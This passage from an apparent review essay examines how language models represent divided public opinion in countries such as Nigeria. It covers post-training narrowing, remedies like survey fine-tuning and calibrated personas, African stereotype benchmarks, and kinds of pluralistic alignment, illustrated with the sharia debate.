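Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, did use African languages. They asked 260 Kenyans, 200 Nigerians, 205 Indians and 30 Americans who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). They then asked eight models the same question. They also asked the models for material such as a film or podcast script about a Nigerian person doing the job, and noted the main character's gender.

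When asked directly, the five general-purpose models followed each country's pattern well, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the scripts, all eight models together shifted towards men by 0.72 points. Kazemi and colleagues list Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba among the languages where the shift was significant, but not Hausa. When the prompts were in English, the shift for India, Kenya and Nigeria was much smaller and not significant, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

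So using a local language can move a model further from local people's perceptions, at least when it writes stories. The scripts resembled film and television, where about three characters in four are male, more than they resembled the survey. But the study can't show which Nigerians the Yoruba scripts misrepresent, because the researchers compared the Hausa and Yoruba scripts with the same pooled Nigerian answers. Those answers came from people who were recruited through Facebook advertisements and chose their survey language. The questions were also about who does a job, and someone who says that most engineers are men may wish that more were women.

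#### Religious groups in Asia

Shankar and colleagues came closer to testing language as a signal of group membership in their study of religious opinion in Asia, because they used several languages for some countries. They asked models Pew's questions in Sinhala, Tamil and English for Sri Lanka, and in Malay, Chinese, Tamil and English for Singapore. In Sri Lanka, most Sinhala speakers are Buddhist, while Tamil speakers are mainly Hindu, Muslim or Christian, so the language used indicates likely religion, much as Hausa does.

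Prompting in local languages and naming a group in the prompt reduced the models' errors about religious views but did not eliminate them. In separate tests for stereotypes, the models consistently rated negative statements about Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. The only local language used for India was Hindi, which hundreds of millions of Indians in the south and east don't speak at home. Prompting in Hindi is therefore not a neutral way to ask for Indian opinion, and the same is true of using Hausa for Nigeria.

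### Whether models do worse in divided countries

Jian and colleagues tested whether models are less accurate for countries whose people disagree more. In each of 59 countries, they measured how far the answers of comparable groups, such as women of different ages, were from those groups' average. They then correlated this distance with how accurately nine open models from 2023 and 2024 had simulated the country. The typical correlation was 0.13, so accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher in more divided countries. With 59 countries, chance alone often produces a correlation that size. The correlations for individual models ranged from −0.40 to 0.23, so at least one model was noticeably less accurate where groups differed more.

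The 59 countries include eight in Africa (Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, though not South Africa) and twelve in Latin America, among them Bolivia and Brazil. The prompts named a group along with the country, but no group was defined by religion or ethnicity, so Nigeria could count as fairly united even if its Muslims and Christians disagreed strongly. The models were also so inaccurate, with average Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.26 to 0.46 from people's answers, that modest differences between groups would have been hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that religious or ethnic division makes no difference.

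#### Agreement as anthropologists measure it

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used prompts that named only the country and asked whether models agree with each other as much as people do. Their method, cultural consensus theory, comes from anthropology, where researchers use it to infer a community's shared answers when no answer key exists. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between every two people's answers across a set of questions.
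2. Find the single pattern that best accounts for these correlations. The share of the variation it explains measures how strong the consensus is.
3. Give each person a "competence" score, from 0 to 1, for how closely they follow the pattern.
4. Average everyone's answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher scores. The result is the consensus answer.

Pothugunta and Lalor did this for World Values Survey respondents and for ten models, each given six wordings of the prompt. They chose five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Malaysia and the United States) and five less diverse ones (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands). Three of the ten countries are Latin American and none is African.

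In the table, "match" is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer, rounded to a whole number, was the same as people's. "Excess agreement" is the strength of the models' consensus minus the strength of people's.

| Topic | Match, less diverse | Match, more diverse | Excess agreement, less diverse | Excess agreement, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.121 | 0.228 |
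| Religious values | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Science and technology | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Ethical values | 0.495 | 0.337 | −0.216 | −0.101 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.360 | 0.440 | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave people's consensus answer, but agreed on it more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other, but on answers that were mostly different from people's. On ethics and well-being, the models agreed with each other less than people did.

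The models matched people's consensus answers about equally often in both sets of countries, averaging 0.50 in the diverse countries and 0.53 in the others across all twelve topics. Their excess agreement was higher in the diverse countries on ten of the twelve topics, averaging 0.09 compared with 0.01. This is suggestive evidence that models may understate disagreement more in diverse countries, but only the difference for well-being was statistically significant. The well-being questions included how often a family had gone without food, medicine or cash. Nearly everyone in Germany or Japan probably answers "never", so the difference may reflect wealth more than ethnic diversity or values.

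Ethnic diversity is also a poor stand-in for disagreement, since Desmet and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two. The models' agreement was measured across different models, so it doesn't show how much one model's answers would vary if it were asked repeatedly to answer as a Peruvian. Five of the models also belong to the Qwen family and may tend to give similar answers.

The method has a more serious flaw when a country has two opposed camps. Suppose half the population answers four questions 1, 4, 1, 4 and the other half answers 4, 1, 4, 1. The correlation between two people is 1 if they are in the same camp and −1 if they are not. A single pattern, which one camp follows and the other reverses, explains all of these correlations, so the consensus strength is 100%. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula ignores the sign when it calculates competence, so everyone also gets the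 top competence score. The consensus answer to every question is then 2.5, which nobody gave.

Real surveys are rarely so extreme, because people in opposing camps still agree on many things. But researchers applying the method to Nigeria or Bolivia should look at the signs before discarding them. If many people's answers run opposite to the main pattern, the country has at least two sets of shared answers, and researchers should estimate a consensus for each.

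## Why training narrows the range of answers and what widens it

Language models' answers to a question often vary less than people's do, partly because the two stages of training reward different things.

### Covering every answer or concentrating on one

In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word of existing text and is penalized when it gave that word a low probability. If half of writers finish a sentence one way and half another, the model does best by giving each ending a probability of one half. In the second stage, the model typically writes its own answers and is rewarded for the ones raters prefer. It loses little reward by never giving an answer that many people hold, as long as raters like the answers it does give.

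The two stages correspond roughly to the two directions of KL divergence. KL(people, model), introduced earlier, averages over the answers people give, while KL(model, people) averages over the answers the model gives. Suppose a population splits 48/2/2/48 on a four-point question. One model spreads its answers evenly, and another takes one side.

| | Even model (25/25/25/25) | One-sided model (94/2/2/2) |
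|---|---|---|
| KL(people, model) | 0.76 | 1.74 |
| KL(model, people) | 1.35 | 0.82 |

The even model scores better in the first direction because the one-sided model gives a probability of only 2% to an answer that 48% of people chose. In the second direction, the one-sided model scores better. It rarely gives that answer, so its error there adds little to the average, whereas half of the even model's answers are options that almost nobody chose.

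Both divergences are zero when a model matches people exactly, and on a yes-or-no question any model could do that. Narrowing there needs another explanation, which is that the reward changes the target. In a common form of the second stage, developers also penalize the model for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is then

target share = base share × *e*^(reward ÷ *β*), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

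where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If a base model splits 60/40, the more common answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and *β* is 0.5, the target is 92/8.

An experiment on American survey questions suggests that this account is incomplete. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on answers from two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common group by more than its share of the examples. This happened with all five training sequences, including training on example answers alone, which uses the same kind of penalty as the first stage. The sequences that ended with rewards for the model's own answers exaggerated the imbalance least, which is the opposite of what the account predicts.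 Letting the models reason before answering also reduced the exaggeration.

If the same holds for Nigeria, collecting opinions in proportion to the population might not be enough, because training could still turn a modest majority into a large one.

### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on SimBench. They sorted the questions by how divided people were, using

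normalized entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …) ÷ log₂(number of options)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when every option is equally popular. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942. It disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and beyond that post-training made the models worse.

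On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24, so post-training tends to make a model's estimates worse when the majority is smaller than about three-quarters. That is a fairly common level of disagreement. In Pew's Nigerian results, the question of whether religion mostly helps society has an entropy of 0.50. The question of whether the Quran should have a great deal of influence on the law, treated as yes-or-no, has an entropy of 0.91 nationally, 0.66 among Christians and 0.98 among Muslims. If SimBench's average pattern holds in Nigeria, post-training would improve a model's estimate for Christians on this question and worsen it for Muslims.

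The correlation is so strong partly because it uses averages over many questions. Individual questions vary far more. A regression that included the model, the dataset and the entropy of people's answers explained only 17% of the variation in error.

The best models on SimBench are nevertheless post-trained. Hu and colleagues explain this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that works through some intermediate quantity and the part that doesn't. Here the intermediate quantity is the entropy of the model's own answers:

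1. Post-training lowered that entropy by 0.11, after allowing for the dataset, the model family and how divided people were.
2. With post-training held constant, each additional unit of entropy went with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the two unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points.
3. With entropy held constant, post-training raised the score by 6.46 points, so the total effect is +4.72.

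Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction-following. Some of it may arise because SimBench uses stated percentages only for post-trained models. When the researchers read option probabilities from those models too, every one they tried scored much lower, often far below zero. The −1.74 therefore probably understates how much narrowing lowers the score of a model that answers in its own voice.

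### Giving varied answers and stating percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the two tasks separately, using three pairs of base and post-trained models. In the first task, which they call emulation, a model repeatedly answered interview questions as one person, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the second, estimation, the model stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the total variation distance from Americans' answers, averaged over the general public and six groups. Guessing an equal share for every option gives a distance of 0.271.

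| | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Every post-trained model was much worse than its base model at emulation, and worse than the equal guess, but two of the three were better at estimation. Post-training therefore seems to leave a model's information about public disagreement largely intact while making the model much less likely to reflect that disagreement in its replies. The post-trained models' replies resembled each other 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' did, judged by shared word pairs, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely.

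In emulation, the base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The share of the real gap that a model reproduces, *f*, was therefore about 0.7 for the base models and about 2 for the post-trained models. If a model's national estimate is right, an *f* of 0.7 would remove 70% of the error from giving every group the national answer, and an *f* of 2 would remove none of it.

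Narrowing the range of answers can be enough to turn some real group differences into stereotypes and erase others. Suppose a model always gives each group's most common answer. On the Quran question, all the Nigerian Muslims it simulates would say yes and all the Christians would say no, a gap of 100 points instead of 42. On the Bible question, both groups would say no, and the real gap of 8 points would disappear.

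The evidence for this split between the two tasks comes from 59 American questions about the economy, and four of the six groups were political. It's also unclear whether the largest commercial models behave the same way, because their developers don't release the base versions.

### Views missing from the text

Some views never reach the model. A base model learns to match the share of text that expresses a view, which may be very different from the share of people who hold it. If a group is 70% rural, and 70% of rural members and 40% of urban members support a policy, true support is 61%. But if urban members write 90% of the group's online text, a model that matched the text perfectly would put support at 43%, and making its answers more varied wouldn't correct the error.

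The evidence for this second cause is mostly indirect. Web pages seldom record whether their author is a farmer or an Aymara speaker, so it is hard to count what these communities have written. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that text explicitly linking a group's identity to its opinions is rare in the data models first learn from. When they told the base model Llama 2 to answer as Americans with different levels of education, its answers didn't follow the real differences between those groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models did follow differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. This may be because those models are newer, but also because Americans write a great deal about what each party thinks. Much less text connects opinions with being Fulani or Guaraní,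 and outsiders probably wrote much of what exists.

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, including Algeria. It separates answers that models withhold from answers they have learned wrongly. The wrongly learned answers are mostly about gender equality, and the researchers expect that only training data from the region will correct them. The study compares models' answers with national averages, so it can't show which Algerians the training data leaves out.

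### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning can address both causes, because it adds information about people's answers and can reward a model for covering all of them. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* gives a model a country, a World Values Survey question and the answer options. Training then reduces KL(people, model), the divergence between the share of the country's respondents who chose each option and the probability the model assigns to it.

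The researchers trained seven models on 46 countries and tested them on others, including eight African countries, such as Nigeria, and a set of medium-income countries, such as Peru, Colombia, Mexico and Puerto Rico. The table shows scores for the post-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

| | Before | After | After, with the wrong country named |
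|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-income countries, questions used in training | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Medium-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

The last column comes from a control in which the prompt named a random country instead of the right one. For the African countries, about three-quarters of the improvement on familiar questions remained, as did more than four-fifths of the improvement on new ones. Most of what the model learned was therefore how people answer these questions in general. Its predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

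This method improves national distributions, but the study doesn't test groups within countries. The test results also omit the survey's 35 questions on religious and ethical values, which the researchers reserved for checking the models during development. Judging by the evidence from Pew, questions like these are the most likely to divide Nigerians.

Suh and colleagues used the same kind of penalty but trained on how groups answered 3,229 American survey questions. The 22 groups were defined by traits such as education, income, religion and party. The Wasserstein distance measured how far the model's answers were from each group's. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, it fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after fine-tuning, on questions from other surveys by the same organization. Giving every answer option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.178, and sampling error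 alone would produce about 0.031. On a different organization's survey, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096.

Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 2 closed 38% to 54% of the gap between prompting and the sampling-error floor for each of the 22 groups. It closed a similar share for age groups that were not in the training data. The researchers also checked whether the model was responding to the group it was told to represent. After fine-tuning, its answers for one level of education were closer to those of people with similar schooling than to those of people with very different schooling, as in the real data.

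The study by Suh and colleagues is the best evidence that any remedy improves group answers, but its data are all American. Its gains were even across groups, whereas fine-tuning in Singapore widened the relative gap between the best- and worst-served groups. Suh and colleagues think their gains were even because they gave each group the same number of training examples. A Nigerian version could do the same, although equal numbers wouldn't make the Fulani survey figures any more precise. It would also have fewer questions, since the World Values Survey offers about 259. In the American study, a random quarter of the data, roughly 800 questions, produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement.

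### Personas built from real respondents

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) adds information to the prompt without changing the model. The researchers turn real World Values Survey respondents' answers to a set of core values questions into short written descriptions, one for each person. The model then answers a different question as each of these people, and the researchers average its option probabilities to estimate the country's answers.

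The study covered 12 models and ten countries, including Ghana, Colombia and Puerto Rico. Without a country in the prompt, Gemma 4 gave answers typical of Catholic Europe. Naming the country moved its answers in the right direction but not far enough. Prompts with value descriptions usually produced more accurate national averages than prompts that named the country or listed demographic facts, with the largest improvements in countries such as Ghana.

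The answers were still much less varied than people's, so the researchers added a calibration step. The obvious way to widen a distribution is to raise the temperature *T*, but on an ordered scale this also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues correct for that with a second term:

new share ∝ (old share)^(1/*T*) × *e*^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the number of the answer option, and *β* (unrelated to the penalty above) is set to keep the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives 2/8/80/10 on a four-point scale, an average of 2.98. Setting *T* to 3 alone gives 13/21/44/22 and lowers the average by about 0.2. Adding the second term gives 8/16/46/30, which is nearly as varied and has the original average. The researchers chose *T* for each question using only the other questions. The spread of the calibrated answers was much closer to the spread of people's answers.

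Calibration widens the national spread of answers but doesn't make the differences between groups more accurate. It leaves each persona's average unchanged, so if the model places Ghana's Muslims and Christians too close together, they stay that way. The added variety comes from each simulated person's answers becoming less predictable. The value descriptions might help with groups, because each comes from a real respondent whose religion and region the survey records. Researchers could test this by comparing the separate averages for Muslim and Christian personas with the real answers, but the study reports only national results.

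### Asking for percentages

The easiest remedy is to ask a post-trained model to estimate how a group's answers divide instead of asking it to answer as a member. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, this cut the error of the post-trained Olmo-3 32B from 0.427 to 0.185 and that of Qwen3-14B from 0.458 to 0.213. These averages include the six American groups, so the improvement isn't confined to the spread of answers within countries. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation test, had an error of 0.142.

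SimBench uses this method for African and Latin American groups, but Hu and colleagues don't report how much it improves on option probabilities for those groups. The method also can't supply views the model hasn't learned. A model that has learned little about how opinions differ among Quechua speakers can still state a precise-looking percentage.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combines percentages for separate groups into a national estimate. It has a model write several perspectives for each group and estimate a distribution of answers for each perspective. It then averages these distributions within each group and weights the groups by their share of the population. Every perspective within a group gets equal weight because nobody knows how common each one is, so a view held by one person in twenty could count as much as the majority's. In Nigeria, the weights for religious and ethnic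 groups would also be estimates.

A developer could vary the opinions a chatbot gives by having it estimate what percentage of people hold each view, then draw an answer at random in those proportions. This would restore variety across many conversations, though each user would still see only one answer.

### Mixing base and post-trained weights

A base model and its post-trained version have the same set of weights (another word for parameters) with different values. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blend the two. In the simplest version,

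mixed weight = (1 − *λ*) × base weight + *λ* × post-trained weight

and their main results use a variant that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. Blending requires no further training.

Blending was intended to reduce overconfidence, which is a form of narrowing on questions that have a correct answer. On a set of difficult science questions, post-training raised the Gemma 3 models' average confidence from about 40% to more than 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Blends were less overconfident and often more accurate than either original model, and a *λ* of about 0.5 worked well across several tests.

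On SimBench, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one. The gain over the post-trained model is only 2.2 points, or less than 0.01 in total variation distance. The study gives no separate results for any region or group, so the improvement could come entirely from national answers or from tasks unrelated to values. Blends closer to the base model also produced more toxic output. The method requires both sets of weights, so outside researchers cannot use it to study GPT or Claude.

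## What a model should match in a divided country

Whether a model should match a national average, a distribution or a group's answers depends on what the answer is for. A sociologist who asks a model to predict a poll wants an accurate prediction, even if the result is ugly, while a Nigerian family asking how to divide an inheritance wants advice.

| Use | What the answer should match |
|---|---|
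| Simulating a survey | The share choosing each option, nationally and in each group |
| Describing a country to an outsider | The same shares, reported as facts, with any large gaps between groups |
| Advising one person | That person's circumstances and stated aims, with the main alternatives |
| Moderating content | One rule for everyone under the same law or platform policy |

We can use surveys to check whether a simulation or description is accurate, but not to decide what advice a model should give, because a view's popularity is not in itself a reason to act on it. When moderating a post, a platform can't reproduce a split in opinion, because the post either stays up or comes down.

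### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect disagreement:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
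- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or a population.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Giving the national average is none of these. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the usual second stage of training, which fits a model to the average preference, treats human variation as noise. They also object to comparing a model's average response with a group's, since both models and groups have a distribution of responses.

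Each kind of pluralism also needs a stated group of people. A model could present the range of views among all Nigerians or only among Nigerian Muslims, and a test of one gives little information about the other. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both an aim and the people who define success. Sixteen assignments in their classification concerned steering towards countries or groups. Only four concerned presenting a range of views, and all four used a general population rather than a particular country or group.

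This gap is surprising because chatbots already do something close to presenting a range of perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes an argument that longer replies typically include a few. Developers can also train models to do this. One earlier system combined the outputs of several community-specific models, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such answers directly. It appears that no one has tested whether Nigerians or Bolivians would recognise the perspectives in these answers.

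### Religious law in Nigeria, answered four ways

Suppose a user asks whether sharia should be part of Nigerian law. The replies below are invented, but they use real figures and positions.

A model that gave the national average might reply, "Islamic law should not have a great deal of influence in Nigeria." The closest national figure comes from Pew, which found that about a third of Nigerians wanted the Quran to have that much influence. The reply contradicts the view of most Nigerian Muslims and gives no sign that anyone disagrees.

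If the model sampled from the distribution instead, one user in three would read that the Quran should have a great deal of influence, and the rest would read that it should not. If the model stated the distribution, it would tell every user that about a third of Nigerians want the Quran to have that much influence, including most Muslims and about one Christian in six. Even that reply would answer a slightly different question from the user's, because Pew has no national figure on sharia itself.

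A model steered to answer as a Nigerian Muslim would probably say that sharia should be the official law for Muslims, as most Nigerian Muslims do. Steering it towards a stated concern produces a more specific answer. For example, a user might ask it to argue for Muslims in Lagos who want to settle family disputes under Islamic law. The reply could draw on the Muslim Public Affairs Centre's *The State of Religious Freedom in Nigeria* (2026). Many northern states have sharia courts, but no southern state recognises sharia for any purpose. Civil arbitration panels operate in all six south-western states without legal recognition, and the centre stresses that they impose nothing on non-Muslims. The model could make this case without knowing the user's religion.

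An Overton-pluralistic reply would be longer, and would include at least these positions:

- Sharia is a comprehensive way of life that Muslims cannot give up under outside pressure. The Supreme Council for Shariah in Nigeria said this after American lawmakers called for an end to sharia, according to allAfrica's *You Can't Stop Sharia Practice in Nigeria, Islamic Council Tells Us Lawmakers* (2026).
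- The state must let Muslims follow sharia in private matters such as marriage and custody, but may not make it criminal law. Amadi (2026), in *Sharia and Nigeria's constitutional democracy*, bases this on two sections of the constitution, one protecting religious practice and one forbidding a state religion.
- Southern states should recognise voluntary civil panels for Muslims, as the Muslim Public Affairs Centre proposes.
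- Nigeria cannot function with sharia and common law side by side. This is the view of the Ndi Igbo Worldwide Union, an advocacy group, in Arise News' *FG, NASS Urged To End Sharia-Common Law Ambiguity*.

This is the most useful of the four replies for most people asking for advice or an explanation. It shows that the dispute is partly about the kind of sharia, which Pew's question doesn't specify. Muslims who favour sharia as official law could support any of the first three positions.

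The reply could still mislead by treating a factual question as a matter of opinion. A speaker quoted by Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, argues that non-Muslims cannot be prosecuted under sharia criminal law, while other critics say that some states have imposed sharia on non-Muslims. Court records could help settle this, so a model should check them rather than just report both claims. The reply could also create false balance by implying that the views have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but nobody seems to have surveyed Nigerians on these four positions.

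### Small minorities and common prejudices

A model that matches the national distribution of views represents a minority only in proportion to its size. Pew Research Center (2025) estimates that Nigeria had about 120 million Muslims, 93 million Christians and 1.25 million people of all other religions or none in 2020. If all 1.25 million held a view that no Muslim or Christian shared, a model sampling from the national distribution would express it in about one in 171 conversations.

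Presenting the range of reasonable answers can make this problem worse. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the range by surveying people, grouping their answers, and keeping those with a minimum level of support. With a threshold of 5%, the view of those 1.25 million people would never appear. A better rule would include any view with substantial support in at least one group. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and small ones are hard to count. The Muslim Public Affairs Centre puts Muslims at 12% of Enugu State and under 1% of the south-east. Enugu is one of five south-eastern states, so the two figures are very hard to reconcile.

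A country's distribution of views also includes prejudice. In an Afrobarometer survey, 77% of Muslims and 68% of Christians said that communities are stronger when they contain people of different ethnic groups, races or religions, according to allAfrica's *Nigerians View Religious Leaders As More Trustworthy, Less Corrupt Than Public Institutions*. The two percentages are close, so the national figure describes both groups fairly well. But a model that sampled from the national distribution would decline to endorse diversity in more than a quarter of its conversations on the subject, and some of those replies would be hostile to diversity.

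A simulated survey should include prejudiced answers. Leaving them out would make a country look more tolerant than it is and give a researcher planning a campaign against discrimination the wrong baseline. When a model gives advice, its developer can exclude some answers however popular they are, as Sorensen and colleagues propose. The drawback is that the developer then decides which popular views are unacceptable.

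Developers also need to know what the prejudices are, and tests built in the United States mostly miss African ones. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent datasets that help fill this gap, draws on telephone interviews with 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Interviewers asked each person for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country. They collected 3,534 stereotypes in English, more than half of them about ethnic groups. In Nigeria, region was the third most common subject, after ethnicity and gender.

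Verma and colleagues then tested whether six commercial models would infer an identity from a trait, or a trait from an identity, without enough context. For instance, a model told that a loud person bought a car shouldn't conclude that the buyer was Yoruba. The table shows how often the models endorsed Nigerian stereotypes.

| Model | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 9.3% |
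| Gemini 2.5 | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7% | 30.7% |

All six models did worse in Hausa. Some of the errors may reflect weaker understanding of the language, but a Hausa speaker would receive the stereotype either way. Newer models have replaced most of the six, but the table gives no reason to assume that a newer model will do better.

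The other dataset, *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,163 stereotypes supplied by 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers paired each stereotype with its opposite, such as "Igbo people are business-oriented" and "Igbo people are not business-oriented", and compared the probabilities that 11 open models gave the two sentences. Nine models gave the stereotype a higher probability in 63% to 78% of pairs, significantly more than the 50% that would show no preference. The effects were strongest for age and profession and less consistent for ethnicity.

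This evidence is weaker than SAFARI's because the models were small and may have scored some sentences higher only because their opposites used rarer words or a negation. Repeating each pair with a different ethnic group would show how much of the difference in scores depends on the group named.

Neither dataset measures how many people believe a stereotype. SAFARI's participants rated how widespread each one was, but these ratings are impressions of other people's views. A developer can therefore use the datasets to check a model's answers for stereotypes, but not to estimate what share of Nigerians believe them.

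### Advice by chance

If a model samples its advice from a distribution, two people with the same problem can get opposite answers. On the question about the Quran's influence, where the split is 33 to 67, the chance of this is 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 44%. For example, a brother and sister who separately ask whether religious law should govern their father's estate could come to the family meeting with confident but opposite answers, not knowing that the difference was due to chance.

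One argument for the lottery is that it would keep minority views in circulation. Sorensen and colleagues point to evidence that opinionated advice from models affects people's judgement, so a model that always gave the majority view to millions of users could make minority views rarer. But showing every user the main alternatives would also keep those views in circulation, without making anybody's advice depend on a random draw. Sampling makes sense for creating many simulated respondents, but it is hard to justify when each answer goes to a real person who will act on it.

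### Steering by religion or ethnicity

A model could also give Muslims the typical Muslim answer and Christians the typical Christian one. On a question that divides the two religions, this might match more people than a national answer would, but it assumes that a person's religious label indicates what that person wants.

Nearly a quarter of Nigerian Muslims in Pew's survey did not say they favoured sharia as official law for Muslims. In 2020, a sharia court sentenced Yahaya Sharif-Aminu, a Sufi Muslim musician from Kano, to death for blasphemy. A higher court overturned the conviction but ordered a retrial, and his lawyers are now challenging the law he was convicted under, as Arab News' *Nigeria top court takes up WhatsApp blasphemy case* reports. A model that assumed he was a typical Kano Muslim would give him the majority view of a legal system that he is asking the Supreme Court to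 limit.

Steering a model by a single attribute can also misrepresent people whose ethnicity and religion don't follow the usual pairing. The Muslim Public Affairs Centre calls Igbo Muslims "a minority within a minority" and reports that other people tell them they are seen as Hausa. A model steered by ethnicity would probably treat an Igbo Muslim as a Christian, and one steered by religion might treat them as a northerner. Sorensen and colleagues recommend considering attributes together for this reason, but each added attribute leaves fewer survey respondents in each group to learn from.

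Steering by identity also needs personal data. A chatbot could ask for a user's religion or guess it from their language, name or location. In some places, a record of the user's religion could be dangerous. The US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom* describes the case of Mubarak Bala, a former Muslim who led Nigeria's humanist association and was then serving a 24-year sentence for insulting Islam. A stored guess that a user had left Islam could expose that person to harm even if the guess was wrong.

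Most of these problems shrink if users choose the perspective themselves. Someone can ask for an Islamic view of inheritance, a secular one or both, without having to tell the model who they are. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn against treating demographic labels as a guide to a group's one true viewpoint. They consider the labels most defensible for defining and checking a reference population. So a developer could use Muslim and Christian survey answers to find errors in a model without sorting its users by religion.

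When users don't specify a perspective, a range of views is the safer default. The models' default answers already resemble some groups' views more than others', so without that range, the people whom those answers fit worst would have to ask for another view.

### Compromise and the national unit

A national average can match a view that hardly anyone holds, as in the invented country of two opposed camps, but it can also be a reasonable compromise. Suppose 40% of a country wants no religious courts, 20% wants them for family matters only, and 40% wants them for family and criminal cases, and that the people at each end prefer the middle option to the opposite end. If the options are numbered 1 to 3, the average is 2, the middle option. Only 20% of people rank it first, but it would beat either alternative by 60 to 40 in a direct vote.

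Nigeria's history partly follows this pattern. According to Amadi, an expert committee reviewing the Northern Region's laws before independence recommended keeping personal sharia but not criminal sharia, and the 1960 constitution adopted that compromise. He argues that it lasted until northern states began introducing criminal sharia in 2000.

But the compromise was legitimate because people with opposing interests negotiated it and wrote it into law. An average of survey answers lacks that authority, even if it matches the compromise. A midpoint can also be useless to someone seeking advice, such as a widow who needs to know which of two courts can hear her case.

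There is still a strong case for using the nation as the unit for some questions. Parliaments, constitutions and supreme courts are mostly national, and a user who asks what the law permits needs the answer for a jurisdiction, regardless of what members of their group would prefer. In a federal country, that jurisdiction may be smaller than the nation. An act that is an offence under Kano's sharia code may be legal in Lagos, so "Nigeria" is too broad a unit for many legal questions.

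Choosing a unit can even mean taking a side in a political dispute. In Bolivia's 2006 referendum on regional autonomy, most voters in Santa Cruz were in favour but most voters nationally were not. The dispute was about whether the nation or the region should decide certain matters. A model that gave the national result as the answer would be assuming that the nation should decide, which many people in Santa Cruz rejected.

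### Content that only some people find harmful

Moderation needs a single decision, so the question is whose judgement of harm should count. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied eight datasets in which people rated content as safe or harmful. They used World Values Survey results to group the raters' countries into cultural zones. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

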